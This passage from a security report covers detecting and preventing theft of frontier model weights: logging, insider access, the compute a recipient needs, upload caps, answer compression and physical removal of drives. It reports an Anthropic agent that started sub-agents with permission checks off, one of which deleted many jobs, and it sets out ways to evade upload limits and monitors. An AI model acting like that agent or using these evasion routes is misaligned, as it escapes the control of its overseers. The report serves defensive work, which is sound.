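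Neither method helps if the system never recorded the event. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's second Risk Report, describes an example. An employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but can't confirm this without a monitoring record. Copying a file would have left everything working, so it might not have led to an investigation.

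Logs can also stop by accident. The same report says that for almost a year, a setting that switched off filters for biological risks on contractors' traffic also switched off the record of what those filters would have flagged. A developer therefore needs an alarm for missing records, especially from machines that are normally busy. Server breakdowns and replacements will cause false alarms.

### When the insider works for the cloud provider

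A cloud company's technician may be able to reach the weights through maintenance systems that the developer can't see, or through physical access to the machines. Encrypting the stored weights helps if the developer controls the key, but the servers still have to decrypt them to run the model.

Confidential computing reduces this exposure by using special hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it. The experts RAND interviewed strongly agreed that it was the next important step for protecting weights, but RAND considered it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

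Cloud customers can see some of what a provider's staff do. Google Cloud's Access Transparency log, for example, records when Google employees access a customer's content. The developer can compare these entries with its own support requests. But the provider produces the log, so the developer is relying on the company whose staff it wants to check.

Anthropic says it requires partners to have equivalent controls, including approval by more than one person, audit logs and protection against insiders. An online critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, questions whether the company can promise enough protection from people at those partners. Anthropic's policy doesn't commit it to stopping sophisticated insiders, but the critique argues that this exclusion doesn't cover employees of Amazon or Google because they can't reasonably be counted as insiders.

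An incident with Anthropic's data-labelling vendors shows how outside access can escape notice, although nobody took any weights. Contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, and used the models for purposes outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the access stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes.

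### What developers claim and what outsiders have tested

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed list of its protections. Its May 2025 report mentions central logs, automatic alerts for suspicious activity, decoys and the two-person rule. The February 2026 and August reports each list ten notable controls. The published version of the August report leaves out caveats on six of its ten and, as ai.rud.is notes, doesn't identify which six.

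Anthropic designed these protections, which it calls ASL-3, mainly to stop criminals, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It counts insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer who can request access is therefore outside the scope of the protections, even if they know little about security. The two-person rule may still stop such a person, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it will.

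OpenAI described a similar approval system in June 2024. Staff need approval from more than one person to access storage containing weights, and the access can expire. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* lists further safeguards for its more dangerous models, including continuous monitoring of security logs and regular outside audits. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends security based on RAND's levels, such as SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with cyberattacks. These documents describe policy and don't show how quickly either company would notice an employee copying a model.

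In a related system, Anthropic uses a language model to check what Claude Code does on employees' computers. In tests described in the February report, the system detected 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and 98–100% of two smaller sets supplied by outside researchers. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. After further automatic filtering, a researcher read about 20 transcripts a week. The evaluation, which Anthropic calls an early pilot, tested the detection of harmful actions by AI agents, so the percentages are weak evidence of how likely the system is to catch an engineer who copies weights by hand.

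Someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tested part of Anthropic's monitoring more independently. In February and March 2026, they spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February report, concerns the automation of research rather than the security of weights.

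Anthropic says outside auditors examined its initial ASL-3 design for protecting weights and suggested important improvements. It also holds security certifications that require audits, and hires outside experts to simulate attacks. An audit can establish that a two-person rule exists, but testing whether anyone would notice a theft requires a practice attempt. RAND includes such attempts at SL4, both automated and manual. Outsiders would learn most from the results if the developer published how many attempts its staff detected, how long detection took and how many false alarms staff handled over the same period.

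Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She based this on her contact with the companies and acknowledged that none of it was public. Her estimate is now well over a year old.

In its roadmap of 19 October 2026, Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This could help connect a strange login in one department with a copying job in another. It would also put a great deal of information about employees in one place, and the company would have to monitor the people who run the system as closely as everyone else.

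## Setup at the destination: computers, staff and money

While someone at the developer copies and packs the weights, the recipient has to arrange for computers that can run the model, staff who can make it work on those computers, and money for both. These preparations don't appear in the developer's logs, but outsiders can sometimes see them. How much they see depends mainly on what the recipient wants to do with the model.

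### Running one copy

The smallest practical setup is a single server. NVIDIA's H200, an AI chip of the kind known as an accelerator, has 141 GB of memory, and NVIDIA sells a server that holds eight of them:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The 1 TB example file fills 1,000 GB of the server's 1,128 GB of accelerator memory, leaving 128 GB for the software and for conversations in progress. That is enough to serve some users at a time, but many long conversations would soon fill it. At half a byte per weight, the model fits on four accelerators, and at two bytes it needs two servers.

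The server draws at most about 10.2 kW, roughly what three or four electric kettles use. According to NVIDIA, the accelerators use up to 5.6 kW of that, at 700 watts each. The largest AI data centre listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, is an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers draw 1,037 MW, enough for about 100,000 of these servers.

A criminal group that wants help with hacking or an intelligence service that wants to study a rival's model may need only one server. The recipient could keep a server in an office building or rent one from a cloud company. Renting creates a customer record, but an order for eight accelerators is routine.

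### Serving a million people, or training further

Nobody publishes the number of servers a stolen model would need for a million users, but two rough estimates are possible. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in 10 seconds. For a 1 kW microwave, that is 10,000 joules. If a million people send ten queries a day each, the average power needed is at most

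10,000,000 × 10,000 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 1.2 MW

The other estimate starts from OpenAI's computers. An Epoch AI newsletter, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts their combined computing power at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each equal to one NVIDIA H100 accelerator. ChatGPT had roughly 900 million weekly users in early 2026, so OpenAI had about 1,900 H100-equivalents per million users. At around 1 kW each, those 1,900 would draw 1.9 MW. That is probably too high for chat alone, because OpenAI also uses its computers for research and training.

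Serving a million chat users would therefore take roughly 1 to 2 MW. People who run AI agents all day use far more. If each of them needed 100 times as much power as a chat user, serving a million of them would take more than 100 MW.

The recipient may also want to train the model further, for example to remove its refusals or improve its Chinese. A common approximation for the number of calculations is

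operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Training a trillion weights on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations. An H200 can theoretically do about 2 × 10^15 a second. At 40% of that speed, the job would take one accelerator about 870 days, or 16 servers with a total of 128 accelerators about a week. Sixteen servers is also about the minimum for adjusting every weight in the usual way, because training keeps roughly 16 bytes in memory for each weight. Methods that adjust only a small add-on need less hardware.

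Training on 10 trillion tokens would take a thousand times as long, so finishing in 90 days would require nearly 10,000 accelerators drawing about 10 MW. But this assumes that the model uses every weight for every token. Kimi K2 uses only about 3% of its weights for each token, and a few hundred accelerators might be enough for a model like that.

### Finding a data centre from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find and measure them, mostly from public information. The researchers often start with a company announcement, news story or social media post that gives only an approximate location. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

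Unlike a warehouse or factory, an AI data centre combines cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air quality permit. The application may give the number of generators, their capacity and the owner's name.

The researchers then estimate how much power the computers use from how much heat the cooling equipment can remove:

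IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit corresponds to a capacity of about 212 MW.

Other estimates may be less accurate, since product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice, and thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can still make an estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because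 it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

The method also works in China, though there are fewer public documents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images and company disclosures.

Satellite images are better for checking on a known site than for finding an unknown one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, so analysts can compare images taken during construction. In April 2025, the builder of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, Tennessee, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas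 turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15. But ordinary images can't show which chips a building contains.

Infrared images can help show whether a site is in use. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. It also warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

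### Sites that nobody has listed

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. By that estimate, 54% was at sites it hadn't listed, though the unlisted share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

Most of that capacity probably isn't secret. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and the 96 sites it lists average about 157 MW. It says that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard building, for example, can hold tens of thousands of accelerators but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

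In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. Their focus was treaties that limit AI development, but the results also apply to a recipient of weights. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

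Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for the 10 MW threshold is a test of one program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the test and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single analysis can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and they don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

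The table combines these thresholds with the estimates for the 1 TB model. The costs use Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which includes the building and land, so they are only a rough guide for a recipient that puts servers in an existing room.

| Use of the model | Accelerators | Power | Approximate cost | View from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | 8 | 10 kW | $0.4 million | Nothing distinctive |
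| A week's training on 10 billion tokens | 128 | 160 kW | $6 million | Ordinary air conditioning |
| A million chat users | 900–1,900 | 1–2 MW | $40–80 million | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 90 days' training on 10 trillion tokens, using every weight | 10,000 | 10 MW | $380 million | Probably recognisable as a data centre |

A chat service with a million users could run in an ordinary-looking commercial building. A recipient that wanted to serve tens of millions of users would need a more visible facility, although it could instead spread the servers over several small sites.

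### Power records and chip shipments

Data centres use a lot of electricity day and night, but most commercial buildings use much less after people go home. An electricity company could search its records for customers with high, steady use. The search would also find cryptocurrency miners, smelters and cold stores. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to investigate, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW.

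A foreign power company is unlikely to hand over its records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that a government could get grid data through espionage, but a site with its own generators might not show up in those data.

Chips are easier to account for than weights, because a chip can be in only one place. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Other records could probably trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That roughly limits the size of any secret data centre, but the recipient of the weights may need only one server, and a million chips would fill 125,000 servers.

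Customs records can show a surge of AI chip imports to a region with no known use for them. A recipient that isn't allowed to buy the chips may use an intermediary, such as a trading company with no data centre of its own. In December 2025, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips. Workers had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a made-up company. An order for a single server is much harder to notice, and the buyer might be a smuggler with no connection to stolen weights.

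Baker and colleagues point out that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, so analysts could use suppliers' records to find a site whose chips arrived unnoticed. This again works best for large sites, because a single server needs no special transformer or cooling plant.

### Hiring people who know the model

A stolen model may need some work before it runs on the recipient's computers. Developers often write their own software for loading and serving a model, and may have designed it for Google's or Amazon's chips. If the recipient has only Huawei accelerators, its engineers have to rewrite parts of that software and check that the model still gives correct answers. That could take weeks or longer, and an experienced engineer from the developer would speed it up.

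The recipient could therefore try to hire people who have run that particular model. Several hires from the same small team would be more suspicious than one, but AI companies often recruit each other's engineers because the same skills are useful for their own models. A job advert asking for experience with popular public software is almost no evidence of a transfer. Asking for experience with a rival's private file format would be much stronger evidence, but a careful recipient wouldn't advertise for it.

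New employees' work may be more informative than their hiring. Suppose a company hires three engineers who ran a rival's model, puts them in a restricted team and gives them no part in its announced products. The reason could be innocent, such as an unannounced product, but a government with a source in the company would know to ask what the engineers are working on.

### Watching AI hardware as banks watch money

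The recipient may also have to pay the seller, the insider or an intermediary. A large consulting fee to a company with no other customers is worth investigating, and so is a server purchase by a business that has never used AI. Either could have an explanation unrelated to model weights, such as tax evasion.

Banks already report suspicious transactions, which helps governments catch money launderers. Wasil and colleagues propose that financial institutions also report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. Officials could compare these reports with customs data. Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent a bank's report from the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

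A more ambitious version would be a shared database that also covers company registers, customs records, building permits, job adverts and satellite images. It could show analysts that a new company with no website has imported servers to an address where someone has requested a large grid connection, even if neither event seemed important to the office that recorded it.

The drawback is the number of reports. American financial firms already file more than 4 million suspicious activity reports a year, most of which have nothing to do with serious crime. A hardware system would need a reporting threshold, and one low enough to catch a single server would also catch universities, hospitals and start-ups. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten summarise would monitor computing clusters above 16 H100s, which is stricter than most proposals. It would still miss the server in the example,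 which has the calculating speed of eight H100s.

Few proposals rely on this kind of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, but only two include financial intelligence and two include monitoring where researchers work. This may be because the proposed treaties are mostly about stopping large training projects, which need far more hardware than a recipient of finished weights does.

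### When the recipient already has the computers

The main objection to looking for preparations is that the most capable recipients may not need any that outsiders can see. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 hyperscale and large data centres in 2023. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, says that by mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 data centres specifically for AI. Huawei's Horinger site alone has enough power for more than 16,000 of the example servers. Setting aside one server would use about 0.006% of the site's power, and serving a million chat users would use about 1%.

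New construction is also ambiguous evidence of a transfer. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The chips are meant for answering users' requests, and there are no current plans to use them for training. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly 1 GW that could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, so outsiders heard about it more than a year in advance. But DeepSeek has its own models to serve, and the building would look the same whichever model it ran. Nothing in either report suggests a transfer.

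The objection is strongest for large states and AI companies. A company that buys servers every month will probably also buy some in the month before a transfer, so the purchase has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Investigators can learn more from hardware when the recipient, such as a criminal group, has no normal reason to own it. If half of the criminal groups expecting a model bought or rented a suitable server, and only 1% of other criminal groups did, the ratio would be 50.

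If a recipient already has plenty of computers, analysts need evidence about what a particular machine is for. A human source or an intercepted message might reveal that staff have been told to clear a server by a certain date, disconnect it from the company network and keep its purpose from their colleagues. Secret research could explain those instructions, but it would be harder to explain why engineers were preparing software for a model with the same number of layers, and the same unpublished dimensions, as a rival's. They might test the software before the weights arrive by using random numbers in their place.

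Analysts can also ask where the recipient's model is supposed to have come from. If an organisation prepares to serve a frontier model but has never had enough computers to train one, it must be getting the model from someone else. Analysts would have to rule out a licence or a planned use of an open model, such as Kimi K2, before concluding that the transfer was covert.

Warning time also varies. A new data centre can give a year or more of warning, but a recipient can clear an existing server in an afternoon. If a source reports that the server is ready, the developer may have only hours to find out whether anyone is about to send the weights.

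## Delivery by network or by hand: size, speed and upload limits

Once the computers at both ends are ready, the sender still has to move the file. If they use a network, the shortest possible delivery time is

time = size ÷ rate

Engineers usually give network speeds in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so the 1 TB example file is 8 trillion bits.

| Rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
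| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days |

The last two rates are slow by modern standards. Many home internet connections can send more than 100 GB a day, and 1 GB a day is less than twice the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. A data centre's connection is normally far faster than any rate in the table, so a transfer takes days only if someone has deliberately limited its speed.

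### Fast, intermediate and slow transfers

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three speeds of transfer by what a defender can still do about each.

A 13-minute transfer finishes before a person can step in, so only an automatic block or a limit already in place will stop it. Even a 2.2-hour transfer leaves little time to check an alarm and get approval to cut the connection.

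An intermediate transfer takes days or weeks. If the developer notices a ten-day transfer on the third day, it has a week to compare logs, revoke passwords and disconnect machines.

If a transfer takes long enough (Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two years), newer models will have overtaken the stolen one by the time it ends. The developer might then lose little to a competitor even if it never notices the theft.

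Slower transfers also give detectors more chances. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that a defender has the same chance *p* of noticing on each day. The chance that a transfer lasting *T* days escapes notice is then

(1 − p)^T

With a 1% chance of detection per day, a one-day transfer escapes notice 99% of the time and a ten-day transfer 90% of the time. A 1,000-day transfer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping notice. That last figure is too low because the days aren't independent. An intruder who goes unnoticed for a month may be using a method that the developer's detectors can't pick up at all, in which case another month of monitoring won't help much.

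### How an upload limit works

An upload limit slows the transfer of stolen weights. Ryan Greenblatt made the case for it in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in 2024 by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Model weights are much larger than most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, so a developer might be able to cap its outgoing data at a level that makes theft very slow but still lets customers get their answers.

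In Greenblatt's design, it works like this:

1. The developer keeps the weights in an inner data centre, where the model produces its answers.
2. Separate computers in an outer data centre deal with customers. They never hold the weights.
3. Customers' questions pass inwards without a limit, since only outgoing data can carry the weights away.
4. Equipment on the outgoing cable counts every byte and sends no more than the allowance.

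The cap applies at the edge of the inner data centre, so it doesn't affect traffic inside, and servers can reload the model as often as needed. The equipment also has an advantage over software that scans outgoing files for suspicious content, because it counts bytes and doesn't have to recognise weights. Encrypting or disguising the file therefore doesn't help the sender.

Ideally, hardware enforces the cap, for example a cable that physically can't carry more than a certain amount of data. If the cap is only a setting on the servers that hold the weights, an intruder who controls those servers can change it. Rinberg and colleagues add that a limit is easy to check, since the program that enforces it should need fewer than 200 lines of code.

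Redwood Research also suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that several independent devices can measure the traffic. The devices could come from different manufacturers, have no internet connection and show their totals on a screen that staff read in person. An intruder would then have to tamper with all of them. The design still has to account for information that doesn't show up in the byte count, such as a signal in the timing of messages.

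The task force that Thiergart co-leads has turned the idea into a formal requirement in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard, a first draft, adapts a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires hardware to limit the data leaving each "Weight Enclave", an isolated network containing the machines that need direct access to the weights. The organisation sets the limit based on the size of its model and who might try to steal it.

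Under the draft, organisations should supplement the cap by recording how much data leaves, looking for unusual patterns and testing their defences. The cap is meant to hold even if all of these measures fail.

### Customers' traffic sets the minimum

A developer can't set its upload cap below the amount of data it needs to send customers. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are also about 1 TB. A cap just high enough for that text would let an intruder who used the full allowance take the weights in about a day.

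This rough estimate starts from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The post assumes two bytes per token, which makes 2 TB, but it gives 500 GB. Correcting that error and keeping the other assumptions (half the tokens are answers, and OpenAI produces four times as many as OpenRouter) gives about 4 TB a day.

Each data centre has its own copy of the weights and its own outgoing cable, so a figure per data centre is more suitable than a company-wide total. A commenter on the post estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of answers per day and that the weights take up 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed. If both figures are near the middle of their ranges, sending out the weights at that rate would still take about a day, but it could take anywhere from a few hours to ten days.

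Greenblatt had hoped for a much stronger result, in which everything a model ever wrote would come to less data than its weights. He reasoned that if customers used a model far more than that, the developer would do better to spend the money on training a better one. He imagined a future model with a 100 TB weights file that wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth. If the developer could compress the books to 0.1 bits per token, the total would be

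8 billion × 100,000 × 0.1 bits = 80 trillion bits = 10 TB

Even an intruder who controlled every outgoing bit would get only a tenth of the file. But models don't seem to have grown that large. The reader's estimate relies partly on Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion weights for Grok 4, which would take up 1.5 to 3 TB. In the 1 TB example, the same books would be ten times the size of the weights. For now, an upload limit is more likely to give the developer time than to make theft impossible.

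Greenblatt himself gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful defence. He noted that he wasn't a security expert and that whether it would work depended on usage figures that only developers have.

### Compressing the answers

The developer can lower the cap by compressing its answers. Text compresses well because much of it is predictable, and a language model is good at predicting text.

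In Greenblatt's scheme, the inner and outer data centres both hold the same small model, which the developer can afford to have stolen. The large model writes an answer, and the small one estimates how likely each token was, given the tokens before it. The inner data centre then sends just enough information for the outer one to work out which token came next. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the small model gave probability *p* takes about

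−log₂(p) bits

A token with a 50% probability takes 1 bit and one with a 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed token of four characters. The outer data centre uses its copy of the small model to recover the exact answer, then sends the answer to the customer.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on real chatbot conversations. Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, compressed the text to about 18% of its original size. Adding LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on particular topics, reduced that to 9%. They also had the large model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On maths and coding problems, this left about 3% of the original size, though the customer no longer gets the original wording.

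In Rinberg and colleagues' most extreme method, a small model attempts the problem and then sends ten yes-or-no questions to the large one. Only the replies leave the inner data centre, which takes ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for an ordinary answer to a hard maths problem. The method closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems and 7–38% on harder ones. The researchers say it isn't ready for use.

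The table shows how long an intruder would need to send the 1 TB file if the developer produced 1 TB of text a day and set the cap to match that text's compressed size. The first two methods were tested on chats and the others mainly on maths, science and coding, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Compression method | Size of the answers | Shortest time to send the weights |
|---|---|---|
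| None | 100% | 1 day |
| Small general-purpose model | 18% | 5–6 days |
| Small model with adapters | 9% | 10–11 days |
| Short rewriting, then compression | 3% | 20–33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no questions | 0.4% or less | 250 days, if it always worked |

The methods that work today therefore stretch a one-day theft to between five days and about a month. That is a big improvement for a security team that needs a few days to investigate. They require some extra computing, because the small model has to process every answer once on each side of the cable.

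A developer can also send less data. Reasoning models often write many tokens that the customer never sees, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing these before an answer leaves the enclave. Redwood Research proposes giving the developer's researchers computers next to the inner data centre, so that their experiments don't use up the main allowance.

Upload limits would protect weights much less if a developer also served video. One minute of video at 5 megabits a second is about 37.5 MB, roughly the size of 9 million tokens of uncompressed text. The draft SL5 standard requires other controls if a model isn't much larger than the output that has to be sent out. A developer that offers both text and video could run the video model in a separate data centre, so that the one holding the more valuable weights wouldn't need a higher upload cap.

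### Anthropic's limits

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block unusually heavy traffic if it suggests that someone is taking the weights.

The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that taking the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had otherwise gained extensive control. It didn't claim that they were already low enough to prevent a theft. Because it didn't publish the limits, outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

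The work of setting a limit brought one benefit sooner. Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says helped it detect and respond to attacks. A security team that knows the usual causes of outgoing traffic can more easily notice traffic that none of them explains.

Bandwidth limits may not cover every copy of the weights. Anthropic's list of the controls its partners must match doesn't mention them, though the list may be incomplete.

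Anthropic described its limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection. In May 2026, it doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years. By October, after building prototypes, it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had concentrated on how much isolation would slow down its staff, and had put less work into the physical security that isolation would also require.

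### Ways around a limit

Brown and colleagues found that weights can be compressed well beyond the formats developers normally use, which shortens a transfer. A developer should therefore compare its upload limit with the size of the smallest version of the model that would still be useful, rather than the size of the file on its own servers.

An intruder can also spread the leak across many servers. Rinberg describes one who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the example file, that is 100 MB per server, which takes less than a second to send at 1 gigabit a second. A limit on each server would have to be extremely low to stop this. A single limit on the shared cable works however many servers are leaking, because all the pieces have to go through that cable.

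The same problem can occur across several data centres. If a developer has ten and each may send 100 GB a day, an intruder who controls all ten could collect 1 TB a day. Breaking into all ten is harder than breaking into one, but the developer still needs to add up the traffic from all of them.

Demand also varies during the day. Suppose compressed answers average 90 GB a day, but peak traffic is three times the average. A cable fast enough for the peak could carry 270 GB a day. An intruder could use the spare 180 GB without delaying any customer and copy out the whole file in under six days.

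A better design lets unused allowance build up to a fixed maximum, a method known as a token bucket (these tokens have nothing to do with a language model's). With a steady allowance of 100 GB a day and a maximum reserve of 50 GB, the most that can leave in *t* days is

50 + 100t GB

Customers can use the reserve at busy times. The intruder now needs at least 9.5 days, and can finish that quickly only by taking the entire allowance. That would leave none for customers, so all their requests would fail, as another reader pointed out to Rinberg. An intruder who took only the spare 10 GB a day would need about 100 days. Taking more without causing failures would mean hiding data in the answers, and detecting that requires a different kind of check.

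### Small leaks and incomplete copies

A patient intruder can stay well below the cap and add up the pieces. Keeping a running total of outgoing data isn't enough to catch this, because customers' answers alone will exceed 1 TB within a couple of weeks. The developer has to subtract the traffic it can explain:

unexplained data = data sent − data needed for customers' answers

If 92 GB leaves in a day and the answers account for 90 GB, someone should look for the other 2 GB, which would add up to the whole file in 500 days. Small thefts can hide within the measurement error, as they can at large nuclear plants. If the developer can measure its traffic only to within 1%, an intruder could take 0.9 GB a day unnoticed and finish in about three years, though the model would probably be obsolete by then.

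The developer can also stop pieces stolen at different times from fitting together. Each layer of a neural network contains many small units called neurons, and their order can change without affecting the model's answers, as long as the connections between layers change to match. Redwood Research suggests shuffling the neurons regularly. An intruder with pieces from before and after a shuffle would have to work out how the order had changed or start again.

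It isn't clear how much of the file a recipient needs. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, but don't test this. The assumption is reasonable because every token passes through the model's layers in turn, so a missing layer in the middle breaks the calculation unless further training can repair it.

Some models may be more useful in pieces than others. Kimi K2 and similar models divide most of their weights among many "experts", only a few of which work on any one token. If a few experts are missing, the model might do badly on some questions and normally on others. Even a fragment that can't run may reveal the sizes of the layers, which a competitor would like to know. A developer that stops a transfer at 60% has prevented full delivery, but the recipient may still have something useful.

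Sometimes the valuable part of a model is small. A company might take an open model, which anyone can download, and train a private LoRA adapter for its own work. Rinberg and colleagues put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB. In an office that normally sends out about 0.7 GB a day, an intruder using all of that capacity could take the adapter in roughly 20 minutes to 7 hours. Upload limits depend on the secret being large, so they do little to protect an adapter of this size.

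### Carrying the weights out on a drive

None of these limits apply to someone who copies the weights onto a drive and walks out. The data never crosses the outgoing cable, so the byte count stays normal. A portable drive that writes 1 GB a second can store the example file in about 17 minutes. OpenAI delivered o3 to Los Alamos in briefcases, which shows how practical it is to carry weights by hand.

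A lower upload limit can make shipping drives more common, because the draft SL5 standard requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. A developer with a 100 GB daily allowance would send a new model to its second data centre by courier rather than wait ten days to upload it. Guards would get used to seeing drives leave, and would need a list of approved shipments to spot unapproved ones. A thief who took one of these encrypted drives would still need the key.

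Searches work best where few people come and go. Redwood Research imagines a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search and scan everyone who leaves, and staff work in groups of five who watch one another. These measures would be expensive in an office but may be manageable in a building that needs only occasional maintenance. Greenblatt accepts that metal detectors could still miss storage containing little or no metal.

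How many people the guards search matters as much as how well they do it. Suppose a search finds a hidden drive 80% of the time. If guards search everyone, they have an 80% chance of catching an insider who carries one out. If they search one person in ten at random, the chance is

0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

Other physical controls make it harder to reach the machines. RAND recommends restricted entry, badges, guards and surveillance for places that hold weights. The draft SL5 standard also bans cameras and wireless devices from the most sensitive areas and requires two people to be present there. These measures leave records that investigators can compare with the computer logs. For example, if someone read the full weights at 2 a.m. when only two technicians were in the room, investigators would have few people to question.

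Port controls stop a computer from writing to a drive that the developer hasn't approved. Staff can block the ports physically, or set the software to reject unknown devices and report them. Anthropic's list of security measures includes device authorisation. Attempts to connect an unknown drive to a server that holds weights should be rare enough that each one justifies an immediate phone call. But an administrator may be able to switch port controls off, and they don't protect the drives already inside the server.

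An inventory can cover those, because a drive, unlike a copied file, goes missing when someone steals it. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 drives, receives 300, destroys 120 and counts 10,179 at the end:

10,000 + 300 − 120 − 10,179 = 1

If a drive is missing, investigators can use its serial number to identify the machine it came from. They can also check serial numbers to detect whether someone has replaced a drive with another of the same type.

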